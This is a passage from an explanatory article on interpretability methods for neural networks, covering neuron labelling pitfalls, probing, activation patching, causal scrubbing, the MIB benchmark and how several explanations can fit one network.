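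Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single label. The one for channel 136 begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each word stands for the probability that the photograph contains that thing. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. The method picks up to ten concepts and fits the weights to activations from the whole range, so the dogs count as well as the snow.

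They tested these descriptions by using them to predict activations on new photographs. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. In a harder test, they replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect description would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. The new method scored 0.07 and the best earlier one 0.02. These neurons either respond to much that the descriptions leave out or depend on the described concepts in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

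### A label that changed with the dataset

A neuron's meaning can also seem to depend on which texts a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, the older language model from the dead-salmon experiment. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from novels, characters took out things like documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

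Each set of sentences suggests a different clear label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also had two people look for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. A clear theme in the top sentences is very weak evidence that a neuron has a special meaning.

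Part of the explanation is that BERT tends to give sentences with similar content similar layer states, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions. The sentences farthest along almost any direction will therefore often be close neighbours with something in common, and what they share will depend on the dataset. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 per direction and another found 1.6.

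Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each dataset into five groups by activation and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each group. If the order of the groups were random, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five only 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and token. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of them, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

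Matched pairs avoid part of this problem because the two sentences share nearly all their content. But a thousand pairs built on the template "The key to the cabinet" cover an even narrower range of English than Quora does. A neuron that separates singular from plural in those sentences might do something else in dialogue or legal text, so the test needs repeating there.

Later researchers have used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for other mistakes. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), which cites the BERT study, warns that simplified versions of a network can lead to misleading conclusions. In 2023, Makelov and coauthors argued that changing a network's activations along a few chosen directions can also create an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024)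 that their definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and coauthors had seen in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its method. This dispute is about interventions and does not affect the BERT result.

### Properties spread over several neurons

So far the problem has been a neuron that responds but has the wrong label. An experimenter can also go wrong by dismissing a neuron that doesn't respond. Here are the activations of two invented neurons for four pairs of sentences:

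| Pair | Neuron 1, singular | Neuron 1, plural | Neuron 2, singular | Neuron 2, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 | 40 | 40 |

Neuron 2 doesn't respond to grammatical number. Neuron 1 does, but its activation varies so much between sentences that no threshold can sort more than five of the eight sentences correctly. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives 0 for every singular sentence and 2 for every plural one. A later neuron can use this difference to separate the two groups perfectly, but it needs neuron 2 to compute it.

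A weighted sum of neuron activations can separate two groups only if at least one neuron has a different average activation in each, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With more layers, a network can separate the groups even if each of these neurons has the same average activation in both. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the two inputs together determine the output, although neither alone helps predict it.

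A different neuron can also change in each pair, or the same neuron's activation can rise in some pairs and fall in others. An experimenter looking for a neuron that always changes in the same direction may find none.

A property can also be spread thinly over many neurons. Suppose each of 400 neurons has a d′ of 0.2 for number, so that a random plural sentence gives a higher activation than a random singular one only about 56% of the time. If the neurons vary independently and equally, the sum of their activations has a d′ of 0.2 × √400 = 4, and a random plural sentence gives a higher sum than a random singular one about 99.8% of the time. Neurons in the same layer often vary together, which can make the gain much smaller.

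Nayan and colleagues report a possible case in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. They compared their probe for evaluation with the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. No feature had a cosine above 0.20 or below −0.20. If the features were all at right angles, it would take at least 25 of them to make up the probe's direction, since each could account for at most 4% (0.20²) of it. Real autoencoder features aren't at right angles, so this is only a rough guide. The autoencoder may also have failed to learn a feature that exists. Nayan and colleagues call the result exploratory and add that it pointed to features for formatting, so the probe may have the same problem as Devbunova's.

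A probe fitted to the whole layer can find a property that no single neuron shows. But it can also use anything else in the layer that differs between the two groups of inputs, so good controls are even more important.

### Ruling labels out

No set of matched pairs can prove a label right, because another property could always have changed in every pair, but one well-chosen group of inputs can be enough to prove it wrong. Devbunova's standard probe flagged the rewritten requests and ignored the MuTual lines, the reverse of what it would have done if it detected evaluation. Testing it on thousands more benchmark questions would never have revealed this. The academic rewrites ruled out formal tone in the same way. The probe may be detecting benchmark format, or something narrower, such as the way the templates break up lines. A recipe with the same line breaks would test the narrower explanation.

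The evidence needed to reject a label depends on how strict the label is. One clear exception refutes "responds only to French". To refute "responds mostly to French", the experimenter has to count how often the neuron responds to other languages in a fair sample of text.

Tests are most efficient when the remaining labels make different predictions. If each test eliminates half of them, ten tests can reduce a thousand candidates to about one. That candidate could still be wrong, because the right label may not have been on the list. Testing inputs that were chosen without a label in mind can help to find what the list missed. For example, the scan of Gemma's vocabulary found that a feature that had seemed to respond only to Italian also responded to "InThe".

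## Whether the network uses the difference

Even a correct label doesn't show that a neuron affects what the network does. A neuron's activation could perfectly track whether the subject is singular or plural while the model produced the same verb at every value of that activation.

A difference in a neuron's activation may leave the network's answer unchanged for several reasons. Later neurons may give the activation a weight close to zero. The effects of the difference may cancel in later layers, as they do for inputs 00 and 11 in the exclusive-or network. The difference may raise a later neuron's sum from −5 to −3, and ReLU turns both into 0. Or its effect on the output may be too small to matter. If the model's score for "is" is 6 higher than for "are", a neuron that narrows the gap by 0.1 doesn't change which verb scores higher.

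### Properties that a task doesn't need

If training removed everything a task didn't need, finding a property in the activations would be good evidence that the network used it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether training does this, using networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this version of the task because it never varied. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of the full dataset, in which tense did vary. They then trained a probe, in this case a small separate network, to predict the tense of other sentences from the activations. They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object. Here is how often the probe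 was right for one of the networks, an LSTM:

| Property | Varied during training | Fixed during training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |

Much of this information came from the list of numbers each word starts with, which an earlier system had learned from ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting lists instead, the probe's accuracy for tense on networks trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. Holding the tense constant during training again made almost no difference.

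They also built an artificial task with strings of letters, where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it from the activations well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well and retained less information about the "c", so spare capacity may be part of why networks keep information they don't need.

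These results don't show that the ordinary networks didn't use tense. A network trained on varied sentences might use it, while doing so would not have helped one trained only on the past tense. But the probe gave nearly the same score in both cases, so we can't use the score to distinguish them.

The networks in this experiment are much older than current language models. The experiment would be hard to repeat on a chatbot, because a model that predicts all kinds of text has some use for tense and number. But the warning still applies. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about autoencoder features, which can predict a property well even if the model doesn't use them.

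### Training networks to be less selective

Selectivity isn't the same as importance either. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers one category of image. They scored each unit with

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. A unit that responds to only one category scores 1.

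Earlier researchers had mostly removed selective units from trained networks and measured the damage, with conflicting results. Removing one unit may do little because other units do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed what the network learned, by training it to minimize

classification error − α × average SI

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. In ResNet18, an image classifier, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% at an α of 5. In another network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy.

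The selectivity might have been spread over several units, where tests of single units would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective weighted sums of units. These sums also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed.

This is good evidence that a network can classify images without many class-selective units, but it doesn't show that a normally trained network makes no use of the ones it has. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. A unit that carries some information about many categories gets a low score, and a curve detector might too. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which removing units that were highly selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

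Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) adds that the less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to cause errors. Much of the later work on whether networks use a difference has returned to trained networks, where researchers replace activations and see what changes.

### Activation patching

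The usual way to do this is *activation patching*. With a neuron that seems to represent plural subjects, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the neuron's activation at "cabinet". Also record the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Suppose it's 2.
2. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and record the same difference. Suppose it's −3.
3. Run the singular sentence again, but replace the neuron's activation at "cabinet" with the saved one. Let the later layers calculate everything else as usual.
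4. Record the difference again. Suppose it's now −1.

The results for the two sentences differ by 5, and the patch moved the result by 2, so this neuron accounts for 40% of the difference. "Is" remains the most likely verb, so an experimenter who checked only that would have missed the effect.

Matched pairs are as useful here as they are for measuring sensitivity. The patch transfers all the information in the activation, including any about the sentence's topic or length. If the two sentences have the same topic and length, those properties can't explain the change.

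Patching in both directions is also useful, because testing only one can miss a neuron's role. Suppose neurons A and B both go from 0 to 1 when the subject becomes plural, and either one is enough to produce "are". Patching A into the singular run then changes the verb, but setting A to 0 in the plural run does nothing because B is still active. If both neurons are necessary, setting A to 0 in the plural run changes the verb, but patching A alone into the singular run does nothing. Patching A and B together would reveal the effect in either direction.

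### Causal scrubbing

The principle behind matched pairs also works in reverse. If a hypothesis treats two inputs as equivalent at some place in the network, swapping their activations there shouldn't change what the network does. For example, if a neuron represents only whether the subject is plural, we should be able to replace its activation on "The dogs near the car" with its activation on "The keys to the cabinet" without changing what the network does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, turns this into a general test.

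In Redwood's example, the input includes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two answers with "or". The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one should be able to replace its activation on the other. Under the hypothesis, A also ignores the second and third numbers, so the test can feed A random values for them. The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing random replacements that the hypothesis allows, and makes them all in the same run.

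Redwood tested a three-part hypothesis about a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On their scale, 100% is the performance of the intact model and 0% is what remains if the correct answers are shuffled. Testing the first and second parts together left 88%, the first and third left 84%, and all three left 72%.

They also studied how a small language model continues repeated text, predicting "B" when "A" reappears after "A B". Their first, simple hypothesis preserved only 35% of the performance. A revised hypothesis that allowed information to take several more routes through the network preserved 86%.

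Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis. If every plural subject in the dataset ended in "s", the hypothesis that a neuron represents plural subjects and the hypothesis that it represents a final "s" would allow the same swaps. The test also can't use approximate matches, which makes it hard to apply to properties that come in degrees, like angle.

It isn't clear how good a score of 72% is, either. One member of the team later said they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these numbers. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, wrote that he was glad the negative results had led them to abandon interpretability research. He suspects that part of the reason few people use the method is that it makes their explanations look bad.

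### States that no input produces

Patching and scrubbing can put a network into a state that no input produces. In the exclusive-or network, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 only if both are on, so the only layer states that inputs can produce are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

Copying h2 = 1 from the run on 11 into the run on 01 changes the layer state to (1, 1) and the output to 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. No input produces that state or that output. The result correctly reflects the weight between h2 and the output, but it doesn't show how the network normally processes 01.

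Suppose a later neuron in a deeper network computes ReLU(−y − 0.5), where y is the output of the small network. Since y is normally 0 or 1, this neuron is normally never active. The patch raises its activation to 0.5, which may change the final answer through a route that the network never otherwise uses.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar problem, found by Makelov and coauthors, in which patching a direction appears to work for the wrong reason. Here is an invented example with three neurons, where the score for "are" over "is" is b + c:

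| Run | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular, patched along a + b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model gets the number from c. Neuron a also responds to number, but nothing later uses it, and b never changes. The direction a + b is 0 for the singular sentence and 1 for the plural one. Patching it adds 0.5 to each neuron, which moves the score halfway to the plural value. This wrongly suggests that the direction carries the number to the verb. Patching a alone has no effect on the score, and patching b alone changes nothing because b is 0 in both runs.

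Such a direction can still be useful to someone who only wants to control the model's output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this was one of the arguments Wu and colleagues made in their reply to Makelov. It is a fair defence of the method as a tool, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs.

### How far better patches help

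One response is to take replacement values from real runs. Redwood prefers this to setting activations to 0 or their average, which can produce values that never occur in the network. But real runs can still supply h2 = 1, which is impossible only in combination with h1 = 1.

Swapping the whole layer state avoids impossible combinations within the layer, because all the values come from the same run. At a bottleneck, though, the output will be exactly what the other input would have given, so the swap can't show which part of the state matters. In a language model, swapping the state at only one token position is more informative, but the new state may not fit with the states at the other positions.

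In the exclusive-or network, the value of h1 determines the value of h2, so changing only h2 always puts the network in a state that no input can produce. We can still calculate what h2 does because we have the whole formula. In a large network, an experimenter who gets a similar result has to consider whether the later layers behave normally in such a state.

Controls help with that. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several:

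- **Null edits** put the neuron's own activation back. The output shouldn't change, so this catches errors in the procedure.
- **Matched-size edits** change the layer state by the same amount in another direction. If they affect the verb just as much, the original patch may only have disrupted the model.
- **Off-target measurements** check whether the patch changes things it shouldn't, such as the tense of the verb.

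Sparse autoencoder features need one more precaution. The decoder never rebuilds the layer state perfectly, so replacing the state with the decoder's version changes more than the chosen feature. The solution is to add only the difference to the original state:

x_new = x + D(f_new − f)

Here x is the original layer state, f is the list of feature activations, f_new is the same list after the edit, and D is the decoder's matrix of weights. If the edit changes nothing, x_new is exactly x. The edited state could still be one that no prompt produces.

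### Comparing methods on the same tasks

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods like these. One half tests how well a method finds the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and the other half tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the "carry" in addition.

Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25. The ones digits add up to 12, so there's a 1 to carry, and the answer is 42. When it adds 30 and 47, there's nothing to carry. If an experimenter has found where the model stores the carry, moving that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the wider theory behind this score, which explains when a simple algorithm faithfully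 describes a network.

These are some results for Llama-3.1, each from the layer where the method did best. "Answer position" means which of the options in a multiple-choice question is right, and "continent" means the continent a city is on:

| What the method swaps | Answer position | Continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 91% | 83% | 65% |
| Selected neurons | 73% | 80% | 58% |
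| Selected autoencoder features | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| The whole state at one token | 68% | 62% | 45% |

The trained directions did best overall, but they had an advantage because the method adjusts them on training examples to maximize this same score. More surprisingly, autoencoder features generally did no better than neurons. This is a reason not to assume that the features are closer than neurons to what the model uses, though they could still be useful for discovering properties nobody had thought of.

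The evidence for a carry was weak. For Gemma-2, another model, the results were no better than chance. *MIB* suggests that these models may not use a carry, or may store it in a way that no linear direction captures. In the other half of the benchmark, patching connections one at a time didn't always find the most important ones, perhaps because it can't predict the effect of changing several together.

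*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries found variables much more successfully by using nonlinear maps between activations and variables. These maps could have found variables that linear directions had missed, but they could also have been flexible enough to compute part of the variables themselves.

### When several explanations pass

The second possibility is serious. In 2025, Denis Sutter and coauthors proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, their maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

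Different prompts almost always produce different layer states, even in an untrained model. In the extreme case, a complicated enough map could therefore be a lookup table that labels every state "singular" or "plural". To change the variable to "plural", the map would switch to a state that happens to lead to the desired output. The swap would pass the test even though all the grammar was in the table.

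Restricting the map to straight directions prevents this, but a model might store some properties in a curved form. *Pareto Probing* (2020) discusses the same problem for probes, which can also learn a task themselves if they are complex enough. It argues for judging a probe's accuracy and complexity together. The comparison with random networks also helps here, as long as the maps are equally complex.

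Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer, either. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough that they could check every *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical steps such as "and" and "or" in 535.8 ways. When they started from two possible algorithms instead, 159 ways of matching them to the network passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

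As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks for which the search found none. Training the network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models also do many things at once, so they may have fewer interpretations than their size suggests, but nobody can carry out a complete search on one.

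The exclusive-or network from earlier has the same ambiguity if we count any output above 0.5 as "yes" and anything else as "no". h1 might count the inputs that are on, or it might only record whether any input is on, so that 1 and 2 mean the same thing. If the second explanation is right, swapping 1 and 2 shouldn't change the answer. Changing h1 from 1 to 2 in the run on 01 moves the output from 1 to 2, which is still "yes", and changing h1 from 2 to 1 in the run on 11 moves the output from 0 to −1, which is still "no". Both explanations fit every swap. We can tell them apart only by looking at the exact output, so a more detailed measurement can sometimes settle the matter.

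Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters if several explanations remain after testing. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a network. But "the network uses h1 as a count" is a claim about what happens inside the network, and passing a test is weak evidence for it if a rival explanation also passes.

### What it takes to represent something

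How much of this evidence we need before saying that a neuron represents plural subjects depends on what we mean by "represents." On the least demanding view, the neuron only has to carry information about them, which matched pairs with new nouns and good controls can establish. The networks trained only on past-tense sentences would then represent tense, even though tense didn't help with their task. This view is informative only for particular neurons or simple directions, since the state of a whole layer carries nearly all the information about the prompt.

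A stricter view also requires the network to use the difference, which is one of Yetman's conditions. To show this, an experimenter has to patch the activation, see the predicted change in the verb, and rule out that the patch worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The absence of that change isn't enough to reject the claim if other neurons could have compensated.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding argued in 2023 for a third requirement, that a representation must be able to be wrong. If "represents a plural subject" just meant "is active", the neuron could never be wrong, because whatever activated it would count as what it represents. A map can show a street in the wrong place, and we can call that an error because we know what the map is meant to show.

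An experimenter could look for such an error in sentence openings like "The key to the cabinets" that the model continues with "are". Suppose the neuron has its usual activation for plural subjects, and lowering it to its usual value for singular subjects changes the verb to "is". That would suggest that the neuron misrepresented the subject and that this caused the wrong verb. Tests that leave out every example the model gets wrong, as *MIB* does, can't find such cases.

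Even then, someone could say that the neuron was correctly representing the nearest noun. The experimenter would then need to show that the activation follows the subject in most sentences where the two nouns differ, and that the model uses the activation to make the verb agree with the subject. It makes sense to call the exception an error only if there is good evidence of what the neuron normally does.
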